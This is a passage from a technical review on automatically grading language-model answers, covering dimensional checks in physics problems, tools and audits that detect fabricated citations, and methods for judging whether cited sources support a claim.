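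They tested this on ten physical problems, including a magnetohydrodynamic generator (which draws power from a conducting fluid moving through a magnetic field), heat convection and laser melting of metal. Each problem had two versions, the original and a harder one that replaced the name of one quantity with a description or a defining relation. Each of three models attempted each version ten times, for 600 trials. GPT-5 mini checked every proposal, and the model that made it could revise it once. A trial succeeded only if the quantities and exponents matched the reference and the proposal passed the review.

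| Model that assigned the dimensions | Success before revision (%) | Success after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5 | 98.5 |

Most of the mistakes involved less familiar quantities. GPT-5 mini treated η in the generator problem as magnetic diffusivity, an area per time, instead of electrical resistivity, and the retrieved definition helped correct this. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini both failed every first attempt at a problem that included the integral of squared velocity over a distance. A recurring mistake was leaving out the factor of length that the integration adds. After revision, both models got all of these trials right.

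The improvement for GPT-4o mini is large, but it's hard to say how much comes from the retrieved records. Every trial used them, so we can't compare the results with those of a checker that works from memory. The checker was also a newer and more accurate model than GPT-4o mini, and its feedback might have helped without any records. For GPT-5 mini, which is closest to current models, the revision corrected the answer in only 4 of 200 trials.

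The check also rejected some correct work. In a problem about surface roughness, every initial assignment was right, but six trials failed because of faults in the checker's corrections or in the records it cited. Those six were about a fifth of the 31 trials that still failed at the end.

### Where the rules accept too much or too little

Different kinds of quantity can have the same exponents. Torque and energy are the standard example. Torque is a force times a lever arm and energy is a force times a distance moved, so both have the exponents (1, 2, −2), and a program that compares only exponents will accept a torque of 50 joules. A grader can only tell them apart by storing a label for the kind of quantity alongside the exponents.

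Angles cause more trouble because they count as dimensionless. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but the sine function in most programming languages takes radians, and the sine of 30 radians is −0.99. Both inputs are plain numbers, so both pass a dimension check. Rotation has the same problem. A motor at 3,000 revolutions per minute turns 50 times per second, which is 314 radians per second. With a torque of 10 N·m, its power is 10 × 314, or about 3.1 kilowatts. A model that multiplies by 50 instead gets 500 watts, which is wrong but has the right unit.

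Temperature scales differ in their zero points as well as in the size of a degree. A temperature of 20 °C is 293.15 kelvin, while a temperature difference of 20 °C is 20 kelvin, so the program has to convert the two differently. If the gas in the vessel is at an absolute pressure of 2 MPa and warms from 20 °C to 40 °C, its pressure rises by the ratio 313.15/293.15, to about 2.14 MPa. Using the ratio 40/20 would wrongly give 4 MPa. Pint, a free Python library for calculating with units, prevents this mistake by raising an error when a program multiplies or divides Celsius temperatures, unless the programmer changes the default. A similar mistake is possible with pressure, since most gauges show the excess over atmospheric pressure, but Pint can't detect it because gauge and absolute pressure have the same unit.

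Logarithmic units can cause a unit check to accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Two machines that each produce 60 decibels of noise produce about 63 decibels together, because decibels are logarithms and the machines' sound powers add, not their decibel values. A program that treats decibels as plain numbers will accept 120. Chemistry texts often define pH as minus the logarithm of a concentration. This definition is sound because it implicitly divides the concentration by 1 mole per litre, but a strict program will reject it because the argument of a logarithm must have no units.

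Particle physicists often work in natural units, in which the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal 1. Mass and energy then have the same dimension, and E = m is a correct way to write E = mc². A unit check can still catch a wrong power of energy, but it cannot distinguish a mass from an energy or a momentum. The grader can restore the missing constants if the kind of quantity is known. For example, a length written as 1/m must be ħ/(mc), because no other powers of ħ and c give a length.

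Empirical formulas probably cause the most false rejections in engineering. A common rule for concrete gives its stiffness in MPa as 4,700 times the square root of its strength in MPa, so a strength of 25 MPa gives a stiffness of 23,500 MPa. A unit check rejects this formula because the square root of a pressure isn't a pressure. But the constant 4,700 has an unstated unit, the square root of a megapascal, which makes the dimensions match. A program that first converts everything to pascals makes a worse error. It takes the square root of 25 million, multiplies by 4,700 and gets 23.5 million Pa, or 23.5 MPa, which is too small by a factor of 1,000. The grader needs to store each such formula with the units it requires, and a model's answer may not state them.

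### A unit filter inside a step-by-step grader

Because wrong quantities can pass a unit check, it makes sense to combine the check with a method that can judge meaning. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a process reward model, a language model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A program first removes the steps that fail a mechanical check, and the reward model then ranks the rest.

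For this to work, a program has to be able to read the solution. A small model extracts the given quantities from the question, each with its value and unit. Each step then consists of an operation, the earlier quantities it uses, and the resulting value and unit. The system has 128 operations for calculation, from addition to the ideal gas law, and 15 for logical moves such as substitution. They cover 94.2% of the steps in the benchmark solutions. For steps that need abstract reasoning, such as explaining why friction is negligible, the system uses only the reward model.

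The program runs three tests on each step. The step must have the right format, its value must match a recalculation to within one part in 100,000, and its unit must match the unit Pint derives. The program discards any step that fails a test, even if the reward model gives it a high score.

The filter is only as reliable as the quantities extracted at the start, and the small model got all of these right in 95.2% of cases. If it recorded the vessel's wall as 10 metres thick instead of 10 millimetres, the program would confirm a stress of 0.1 MPa. The axial formula would pass even with perfect extraction, because there is no special operation for stress in a cylinder, and pr/(2t) would be a series of multiplications and divisions, all of them correct.

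To teach the reward model to catch such steps, Zi and colleagues trained it on wrong steps that pass the filter. GPT-5.2 takes a correct step and proposes replacing either the formula with another from the same field or a quantity with another of the same unit, such as the initial speed with the final speed. A program then recalculates the result so that the arithmetic and units are correct. For example, if a 1,000 kg car brakes from 30 to 10 metres per second, its initial kinetic energy is 450 kilojoules. The altered step would give 50 kilojoules, and its only error would be using the final speed.

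The paper's example is easier. The task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 metres per second, which is 9 joules, but the wrong step calculates its momentum, 6 kg·m/s. The step passes because the filter only checks whether the momentum is correct. Comparing the final unit with the required unit would expose the mistake without a reward model.

The training set pairs 140,000 correct steps with 140,000 altered ones. For each pair, the training penalty is max(0, 0.5 − (R⁺ − R⁻)), where R⁺ and R⁻ are the scores, between 0 and 1, of the correct and altered steps. The penalty is zero when the correct step scores at least 0.5 higher. In use, the system keeps eight partial solutions at a time and samples four possible next steps for each. It filters these steps, scores the ones that pass and keeps the eight best continuations.

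The filter improved every average score that Zi and colleagues report. The last column of this table gives the best score among the other reward models they compared:

| Test | Reward model alone | With the filter | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (finding errors in solutions) | 68.8 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| PRMBench, simplicity | 53.3 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| PRMBench, soundness | 69.0 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
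| PRMBench, sensitivity | 73.3 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Choosing among eight solutions (% correct) | 47.8 | 51.5 | 49.4 |

The gain over the best existing models is small. In the last row, taking the most common of the eight answers gets 48.1%, so the reward model alone did no better than majority voting. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. On ProcessBench's Omni-MATH problems, the full system located the error in 56.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 82.5% of correct ones, wrongly rejecting the other 17.5%.

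The structured format produced almost none of the gains by itself. Adding the filter raised the score on the MATH problems by 4.3 points, an ordinary reward model added 3.4, and training on the altered steps added 3.8. Both kinds of alteration seem necessary, since training on an even mixture of swapped formulas and swapped quantities gave a ProcessBench score of 75.4, compared with 71.2 for formulas alone and 70.9 for quantities alone.

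Zi and colleagues also used 200 MATH problems to compare their system with a model that writes ordinary Python. On the longer problems, their system got 78% right and the Python model got 67%. The Python code ran without an error message but contained faulty logic in 21% of the longer problems, compared with 5% for their system.

Probably little of this is due to checking units, because ProcessBench, PRMBench and MATH consist mainly of mathematics problems, where most quantities have no unit. The filter's effect there must come mostly from recalculating the arithmetic. A separate test on physics and chemistry questions provides better evidence. For this test, the reward model received extra training on 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered steps, and the filter added 3.6 points on average. But the comparison switches the arithmetic and unit tests on and off together, so it can't support Zi and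 colleagues' conclusion that failures in physical reasoning come mainly from structural and dimensional errors such as botched conversions. Small differences also call for some caution because the paper's text and tables disagree in places. For example, the OlympiadBench score is 69.8 in the text and 68.9 in the table.

### How often models get units wrong

None of the studies here measures how often a current frontier model's answers contain a unit error, and there may be no such figure yet. Several classify the errors in wrong answers, and few of those are unit errors. Gull and colleagues had a domain expert label a sample of wrong engineering answers, and unit and dimension errors were nearly absent. The expert recorded only the most fundamental error in each answer, though, so an answer with a wrong formula and a wrong unit counted as a formula error. In condensed matter physics, Wang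 and colleagues put unit errors at under 2% of all errors for models from 2025, but GPT-4o assigned the labels, and a separate category for inconsistent notation also included misused units. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics problems, counts conversion errors together with arithmetic mistakes and gives no separate figure.

Smaller models can do much worse when the task is unit conversion itself. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, a Mistral model got 301 of 1,000 conversion problems wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Calculating in millimetres and writing metres would produce this kind of error, but the outputs don't show how the errors arose. The problems came from only four templates, and results varied between them, so 30% isn't a general error rate.

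Models may also find a unit error early in a solution harder to notice than an arithmetic error. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in partly finished solutions and had models continue them. The models often stopped to recheck after an arithmetic error, but they frequently carried unit errors through without comment. In one case, GPT-4o mini accepted a wrong intermediate value, converted it correctly and reported 9,600 seconds. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were largely unaffected. Many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so some apparent unit errors may be correct answers in another unit.

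## Whether a cited work exists

A program can check a unit with a few rules, but it has to look up a citation. Citation existence means that somebody published the cited work with the stated authors, title, year and identifier. The identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each paper, or a number from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Checkers often flag real papers because databases have gaps and genuine references contain mistakes.

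### Exact, corrupted and invented references

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that sorts references into three classes. An exact match refers to a real work and gets its details right, apart from formatting such as "et al." A corrupted reference refers to a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as an author or the year. An invented reference doesn't match any real work closely enough for that work to be the one intended. The paper calls corrupted and invented references minor and major hallucinations, after the usual word for false content from a language model. A reader can correct a corrupted reference by finding the real work, which isn't possible with an invented one.

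Studies differ on how to classify a reference that gives the wrong DOI for a real paper. CiteCheck would class it as corrupted. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses only the labels "real" and "fake", and counts this reference as fake because one field contradicts the record. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks only for the title, so it counts the cited work as existing.

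Preprints cause a different problem, because authors often change the title before a journal publishes the paper. If a model cites the old title and the databases hold only the new one, a title search finds nothing, though an arXiv number may still lead to the paper. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) traces a reference to a paper whose title is only close in meaning if an identifier in the reference points to that paper. CiteAudit's rules let the year and venue differ between versions but require a strict title match, so they would probably reject a reference that uses the old title.

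An old technical report or a paper in a small non-English journal may not be in any database. A reference to it then looks like an invented one, and CiteCheck would label it as invented. Tong and colleagues call a reference unrecoverable when the evidence doesn't point to a single source, but they note that the work may still exist. The same is true after any failed search, which shows only that the databases searched have no matching record.

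### How a checker works

CiteCheck first extracts the title, authors, year and identifiers from the reference, using a rule-based parser, or a language model if the parser fails. Mistakes in this step affect every later one. For example, if the parser mistakes the journal's name for the title, CiteCheck will search for a paper that doesn't exist.

The checker then queries several databases in turn. It can look up the citation directly on arXiv, then try Crossref (a registry of DOIs), then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large free indexes of academic work. If none returns a reliable match, a language model searches the web.

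To choose among the candidates, the checker mainly compares titles. It counts the edits, meaning single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions, that turn one title into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − number of edits / length of the longer title)

Suppose the invented reference in the vessel answer is called "Stresses in thin cylinders under internal pressure", and a real paper has the same title with "external" instead of "internal". The titles have 50 characters each and differ in two, so their similarity is 96. That is high enough to make the real paper a candidate, but the two titles describe different physics.

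Next, a judge model compares the reference with the best candidate's record and scores the match from 0 to 10. CiteCheck uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this. Because the judge has the retrieved record, it doesn't need to rely on its training data to determine whether the paper exists.

A reference counts as exact if it scores 7.25 or above and as invented if it scores below 1.25. Khajavi and colleagues tried different thresholds on 190 references and kept the pair that worked best. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 2 and 3 for citations that describe a different paper or are heavily corrupted, but these thresholds put them in the same class as citations with a wrong year. That may suit test data in which every invented reference is wholly made up, but real errors are probably not always so clear-cut.

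Finally, doubtful cases go to a reviewer, which in CiteCheck is a second call to a language model. The reviewer handles references whose link or arXiv number leads to a real paper with a very different title. Under its instructions, a matching identifier isn't enough, since an invented title can appear with a real link.

Some checkers use a fixed formula instead of a judge. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) weights title similarity at 60%, authors at 25% and journal at 15%. A total of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the vessel's invented reference has no author or journal in common with the real paper, it scores 0.60 × 96 = 57.6, and the checker flags it. But the formula replaces a missing field with the title score, so an invented reference can score higher by leaving out details. The same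 reference scores 72 if it omits the journal, and 96, which counts as "verified", if it omits the authors too.

Neralla and colleagues tested the formula on 100 invented or corrupted references that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection, had found in accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The checker labeled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. In the partial group, the average title score was 93.6 and the average author score was 8.1, so a checker that looked only at titles would have accepted most of them. The test contained no genuine references, so it doesn't show how often the formula flags a real paper.

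### Test results for CiteCheck, CiteAudit and CiteAnchor

Khajavi and colleagues tested CiteCheck on references to 982 real physics works. They left 356 unchanged and used GPT-4o mini to corrupt details in 300 and rewrite the other 326 into papers that don't exist. Of the 792 references not used to set thresholds, CiteCheck put 88.9% in the right one of these three classes. The best baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples, got 83.2% right, and the same model without search or examples got 70.1%.

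CiteCheck rarely gets invented references wrong. Its F1 score is 98.3 out of 100 for invented references and 81.7 for corrupted ones. F1 is high only if a checker finds most members of a class and seldom puts anything else in it. But the invented references may have been too easy to detect. GPT-4o mini had to include a made-up name in every title, such as "the HelioTrace Method", and 85% of the original references lead to arXiv, where papers are easy to look up.

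Shi and colleagues used two test sets. The first contained 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 faulty ones that they generated by altering references. The second contained 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts. A false rejection here is a genuine reference that was flagged.

| Checker | False rejections, generated set (%) | False acceptances, generated set (%) | False rejections, real manuscripts (%) | False acceptances, real manuscripts (%) |
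|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2 | 24.8 | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| GPTZero | 17.4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 47.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8 | 1.0 | 26.2 | 25.3 |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the generated set but nearly half of those in real manuscripts. This may be because references in manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two sets agree well, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in both. But their statistical test leaves out the genuine references, and GPTZero wrongly rejected 17% of those in the generated set and 47% in the manuscripts. A checker's results on generated errors therefore don't reliably predict how many genuine references it will flag in real manuscripts.

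Tong and colleagues ran their own checker, CiteAnchor, on the same references from real manuscripts. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, CiteAnchor had a false rejection rate of 1.9% and a false acceptance rate of 19.1%, compared with 4.2% and 22.7% for CiteAudit's procedure with the same model. With its original model, Gemini 3 Flash, CiteAudit had accepted only 4.9% of the faulty references, so changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the procedure. CiteAnchor's F1 score of 0.841 is barely higher than the original CiteAudit's 0.838. CiteAnchor flags fewer genuine papers than the original CiteAudit but misses more faulty references.

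Tong and colleagues also examined the errors in CiteAudit's "fake" references. Of the 423 they kept after quality control, 252 could be traced to a single real work, and in 185 of these only the author names were wrong. Most of the "fakes" in this test are therefore corrupted references to real papers.

CiteAnchor checks a reference for errors and identifies the real work it refers to, if any, in separate steps. It also distinguishes a record that contradicts the reference from one that lacks the field being checked. When GPT-5.6 Luna did the error check and the identification in a single step from the same records, F1 fell from 0.841 to 0.643.

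Plain web search is particularly weak at catching invented papers because a web page may repeat the false reference. One invented reference, to a survey on deploying language models, had an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. CiteAudit accepted it and cited a page that reproduced the title and authors. CiteAnchor rejected it because no bibliographic record had that title. CiteAnchor correctly reported an error and offered no replacement for 92.4% of the 171 references with no traceable source, compared with 31.0% for the same model with ordinary web search.

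### Five public tools

Researchers who build a checker usually test it themselves, so an outside comparison is useful. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five public tools on three documents (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026). They had checked the documents' 104 references by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from a wrong DOI to a work that nobody could verify.

| Tool | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Problem references missed (of 33) |
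|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 | 15 |
| Hallucinator | 28 | 4 |
| CheckIfExist | 34 | 2 |
| RefChecker | 36 | 1 |
| HalRef | 53 | 9 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 28% of the genuine references and missed almost half of the problem ones. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered only three documents, but all five tools flagged too many genuine references for anyone to accept a flag without checking it.

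Badalova and Mayr attribute the failures to several causes. The tools often misread references in PDF files, and some are sensitive to small differences in how BibTeX, a common format for reference data, is written. Databases are incomplete and limit how many queries a tool can send. Some tools also depend on separate extraction software that users must set up correctly. Badalova and Mayr don't say how many errors each cause produced, so it isn't clear which fix would help most.

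HalRef is designed for papers in the layout of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of the ACL's archive, arXiv and a computer-science index. Either tool would probably produce many false alarms on a mechanical engineer's reference list.

### Two audits of published papers

Two research groups have each audited about 2.5 million papers for fabricated references. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues (2026) reported 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone, about 36 times as many.

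The choice of papers explains only part of this gap. The Lancet audit covers PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues add three preprint sites, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, but most of their total still comes from PubMed Central. For August 2025 they estimate 8,140 invented references there, out of 12,738 across all four sources. That one month is already twice the Lancet letter's count for more than three years. (The 8,140 appears to be scaled up from a 10% sample. The sample averages about 283,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that, their estimated rate, is about 760.)

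The definitions probably matter more. The Lancet audit checked only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. It counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier's record didn't match the citation and the title was missing from the major databases. But an invented paper has no identifier, so many invented references probably never entered this count. Zhao and colleagues can check a reference without an identifier, as long as it has a title.

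Topaz and colleagues flagged individual references, filtered them automatically and then checked them by hand. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated a total without deciding which references were invented. They searched for every title, removed non-academic sources and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Because some genuine references always fail such a search, Zhao and colleagues treated the failure rate before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as ordinary error and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

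The figure of 146,932 is far less exact than it looks, because their data end in August 2025 and the rest of the year is a forecast from a fitted growth curve.

Several matching rules lower the estimate. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, titles within three edits of each other count as a match, so "Stresses in thin cylinders under internal pressure" would match a real paper called "Stresses in thin cylinders under external pressure". For PubMed Central, the team dropped references to any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This avoids mistaking obscure journals for invented ones, but it also removes references that name an invented journal.

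Eight students then searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four sources. In all four samples, the proportion of invented references agreed with the statistical estimate within the margin of error. This supports Zhao and colleagues' higher total, although samples of 100 leave a wide margin of error.

The gap between the two audits is narrower when we compare papers instead of references. The Lancet audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers in 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of PubMed Central papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10% of the list, had risen by 1.43 percentage points, or about one paper in 70. These figures differ by a factor of six or seven, which the identifier requirement might largely explain. Both audits found that the problem is growing. In the Lancet audit, the rate rose from one in 2,828 papers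 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Neither audit proves that a language model produced any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate manipulation.

### How often models invent citations

These audits cover published papers, whose authors, editors and reviewers had a chance to remove bad references. The rate in a model's raw answers can be much higher. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Zhao and colleagues list experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which the rate ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, depending on the model and task. These figures are too old to describe the best current models.

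*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports on 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. None of the 3,030 responses to questions that didn't ask for sources contained a formal citation, so invented citations appeared only when the prompt asked for references. When at least three models gave the same citation, accuracy was 95.6%, up from 16.5%. But requiring that agreement discards any genuine paper that only one or two of the models cite.

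There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of how often current models invent citations with and without web search. The nearest evidence is about checking citations. In the test by Khajavi and colleagues, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 70.1% to 81.6% when the model was given no worked examples. Search should also help a model that writes references, since it can copy details from a real page. But that page may repeat an invented reference, and the model may still add references from memory.

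### Why rare errors produce many false alarms

A checker that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine references, far fewer than any checker tested on real manuscripts, would raise about 97,000 false alarms on the Lancet audit's 97.1 million references. Even if it caught all 4,046 fabricated references, only 4% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 24,000 genuine references.

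In general, if b is the share of references that are invented, the share of flags that are right is

b(1 − A) / [b(1 − A) + (1 − b)R]

where A is the false acceptance rate and R is the false rejection rate. The next table assumes that the checker catches every invented reference, so A is zero. The last column uses CiteAnchor's false rejection rate on real manuscripts.

| References being checked | Share invented (%) | Flags that are right if R = 0.1% (%) | Flags that are right if R = 1.9% (%) |
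|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, Lancet count | 0.004 | 4 | 0.2 |
| PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 | 0.27 | 73 | 12 |
| SSRN, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 | 1.91 | 95 | 51 |
| GPT-4's answers in 2023 | 18 | over 99 | 92 |

The same checker can therefore be nearly useless for screening journals but quite reliable for screening a chatbot's answer. If GPT-4 had written the vessel answer in 2023, a flagged reference would almost certainly have been invented. For a current model that invents one reference in a thousand, most of the references CiteAnchor flagged would be real.

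### Human review and sanctions

False alarms also add up within a single paper. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references on average. If a checker wrongly flags 1.9% of genuine references and its errors are independent, a paper with 50 genuine references has about a 60% chance of at least one false flag. A conference with 10,000 such papers would get about 9,500 false flags, which would take about 800 hours to clear at five minutes each.

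Having a person review the flags makes a big difference. Suppose the reviewer in the Lancet example upholds every correct flag and mistakenly upholds 1% of the false alarms. The 97,000 false alarms then fall to about 970, and 81% of the remaining flags are correct. Tong and colleagues report that NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, both used automated reference checks and sent the flagged references to human reviewers. Human reviewers need to see the record that triggered each flag, or they have to repeat the search.

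Ordinary review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references pass arXiv's moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. Badalova and Mayr report that checks on the final versions of papers accepted at ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 of them.

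Penalties for hallucinated references are getting tougher. Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 *Nature* news article headlined "Researchers who use hallucinated references to face arXiv ban", and the ACL has issued a statement on rejecting papers with such references without review. Wrongly flagging a real reference is now much more harmful, since an innocent author could lose a publication because of a gap in a database.

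A corrupted reference, such as one with a wrong author list, can come from a language model, a careless researcher or a faulty database entry. Tong and colleagues warn that a "fake" verdict doesn't establish that the author used a language model, fabricated anything deliberately or committed misconduct. A ban is easier to justify when a person has confirmed that the reference is invented and the cited work doesn't exist. Even then, the author may have copied it in good faith from another paper's reference list.

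## Whether a source supports the claim

The second paper cited in the vessel answer exists. If its title, authors and DOI are all correct, the citation passes every check in the previous section. But the paper is about cylinders buckling under external pressure, so it does not support the formula. A grader can only find this out by comparing the claim with the text of the paper.

### Support and truth

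A source can support all of a claim, support part of it, contradict it, or not address it. Suppose an answer says the hoop stress in a thin cylinder is pr/t and this formula was first published in Germany. A handbook that gives the formula but not its history supports only the first part of the claim.

Whether the claim is true is a separate question:

| Claim | Cited source | Verdict on support | Is the claim true? |
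|---|---|---|---|
| The hoop stress is pr/t | Handbook page on thin cylinders | supported | yes |
| The hoop stress is pr/t | Paper on buckling | not addressed | yes |
| The hoop stress is pr/(2t) | Handbook page on thin cylinders | contradicted | no |
| The hoop stress is pr/(2t) | Lecture notes with a misprint | supported | no |

A grader that checks only whether the cited source supports the claim will reject the correct formula when the answer cites the buckling paper and accept the wrong one when it cites the misprinted notes.

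Graders use different sets of verdicts. For the data behind BioACE, medical informatics experts labelled each cited abstract as supporting, contradicting, neutral or not relevant. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, asked judges for a 1 or a 0, where 0 covers both claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. Combining these loses useful information, because a contradicted claim is probably wrong, while an unaddressed claim may only need a better citation.

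"Partly supported" is the least clear verdict. Developers use it to train deep-research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) rates a statement as partially supported if the source backs more than half of it, even if a small part contradicts the source. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives partial support half a point. Like partial credit for formulas, this could reward an answer that gets only the most important detail wrong, such as the direction of a stress.

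### Four hard cases

Suppose an answer says that a compound slows tumour growth and cites an experiment in mice. The source supports the literal claim, which doesn't name a species, but most readers will assume the claim is about people, whom the experiment didn't test. The most useful verdict is conditional support, with the condition stated. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a system that labels each source as fully or conditionally supporting or refuting the claim, and lists the conditions, such as a small sample or a study in mice.

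When an answer cites a correlation as evidence of a cause, the error is hard to notice because the claim and the source share most of their words. A survey might find that coffee drinkers have less liver disease, and an answer might cite it for the claim that coffee prevents liver disease. The survey supports the association, but coffee drinkers may differ from other people in other ways, such as how much alcohol they drink. A grader can check what kind of study the source is before judging a causal claim. A randomised trial could support the claim about coffee, but a survey rarely can by itself.

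An abstract can also overstate its paper's results, for example by saying that a treatment improved patients' health when only one of six measures improved. BioACE checks claims only against titles and abstracts, so it would probably accept a claim that repeats the overstatement. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) starts with the abstract and retrieves passages from the full text when the verdict is uncertain. This saves work, but an overstated abstract may produce a confident verdict, and then the system never retrieves the full text. For claims about how large or general an effect is, checking the results directly is safer.

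Retracted papers are a problem for citation checks because their text still contains the retracted findings. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records that reported higher death rates among Covid-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine. The journal retracted the paper two weeks later, after three of its authors said they could no longer vouch for the data. An answer that reports the finding and cites the paper would pass any check of citation support. Citation counts and journal prestige, which SciTrue displays next to each source, don't show whether a paper has been retracted. The grader has to look up the paper's status, for example in the Retraction Watch database, and check whether the answer mentions the retraction.

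### From a claim to a verdict

The practice of checking long answers against retrieved sources largely began with FActScore (2023), which checks each fact in a generated biography against Wikipedia, and SAFE (2024), which uses Google searches instead. Current graders follow roughly the same steps.

The grader isolates the claim with its conditions, as the first section described, then writes search queries unless it only needs to check the cited source. For the vessel, "largest stress in a thin cylinder under internal pressure" is a better query than "thin cylinder stress pr/(2t)" because it doesn't assume the answer. The second query will mostly find pages that contain that formula, which makes the claim look well supported.

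The grader then fetches documents and selects passages. Gupta and colleagues tested how much text the judge needs. Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, had an F1 score of 76.6 with the whole abstract and 77.1 with only the sentence most similar to the claim. So a single sentence is usually enough, at least for abstracts. In a handbook, though, a sentence such as "The stress is then pr/(2t)" might rely on the previous sentence to specify the axial direction.

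A judge then compares the passages with the claim. Leung and colleagues prompt the judge to check whether the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates appear in the source, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them.

Finally, the grader combines the verdicts. One version of BioACE splits both the sentence and the abstract into single facts, and labels the whole pair as contradicting if it finds even one contradiction. The paper is inconsistent about support. Its text requires support for only one fact in the sentence, but its instructions to the judge require support for every fact. DR Tulu also scores claims that have no citation, giving 0 if a judge decides that the claim needs one and 1 otherwise.

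Accepting a claim as soon as any passage supports it is risky. If a judge wrongly finds support in 1% of irrelevant passages and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of finding false support in at least one of 100 such passages. Gupta and colleagues checked answer sentences against up to 100 abstracts from a search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. With some models, the share of sentences judged supported kept rising until about the 90th abstract. Some of that rise probably came from real evidence that the search ranked low, but some may have come from false support.

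### BioACE and SciTrue

Gupta and colleagues compared automatic citation checks with expert labels on 30 systems' answers to 40 medical questions. The best F1 score was about 79, and neither the choice of model nor extra training made much difference. This score is less impressive than it sounds because most of the citations in the data were good. If 65% were good, a grader that accepted every citation would reach an F1 of 79 for the supported class.

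Gupta and colleagues also ranked the 30 systems by the share of their citations that support the text, using the automatic judge's verdicts and then the experts'. They compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.38 when the judge read whole abstracts and 0.58 when the judge compared lists of single facts. When the systems were ranked by the share of citations that contradict the text, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.40, respectively. These correlations are too low for the judge to be used to choose between systems of similar quality. A judge can get most individual citations right and still rank systems badly if its errors favour some systems over others.

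SciTrue starts from a claim rather than a finished answer. It searches Semantic Scholar, extracts the most relevant sentence from each paper, and labels it as a main finding, background or a limitation. This catches the common mistake of citing a paper for something its introduction merely attributes to others. GPT-4o then writes a summary with a link for every statement and a verdict of fully, mostly, partially or not supported.

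Tan and colleagues compared SciTrue with two commercial models that search the web. Each system processed 60 claims with five sources per claim, such as "School uniforms reduce bullying and misbehaviour." Two people with science degrees then answered yes-or-no questions about each of the 300 links between a claim and a source:

| Share of links that passed (%) | SciTrue | GPT-4o with search | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
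|---|---|---|---|
| The source is an academic paper | 94.2 | 48.2 | 43.8 |
| The cited statement appears in the source | 96.7 | 74.8 | 81.0 |
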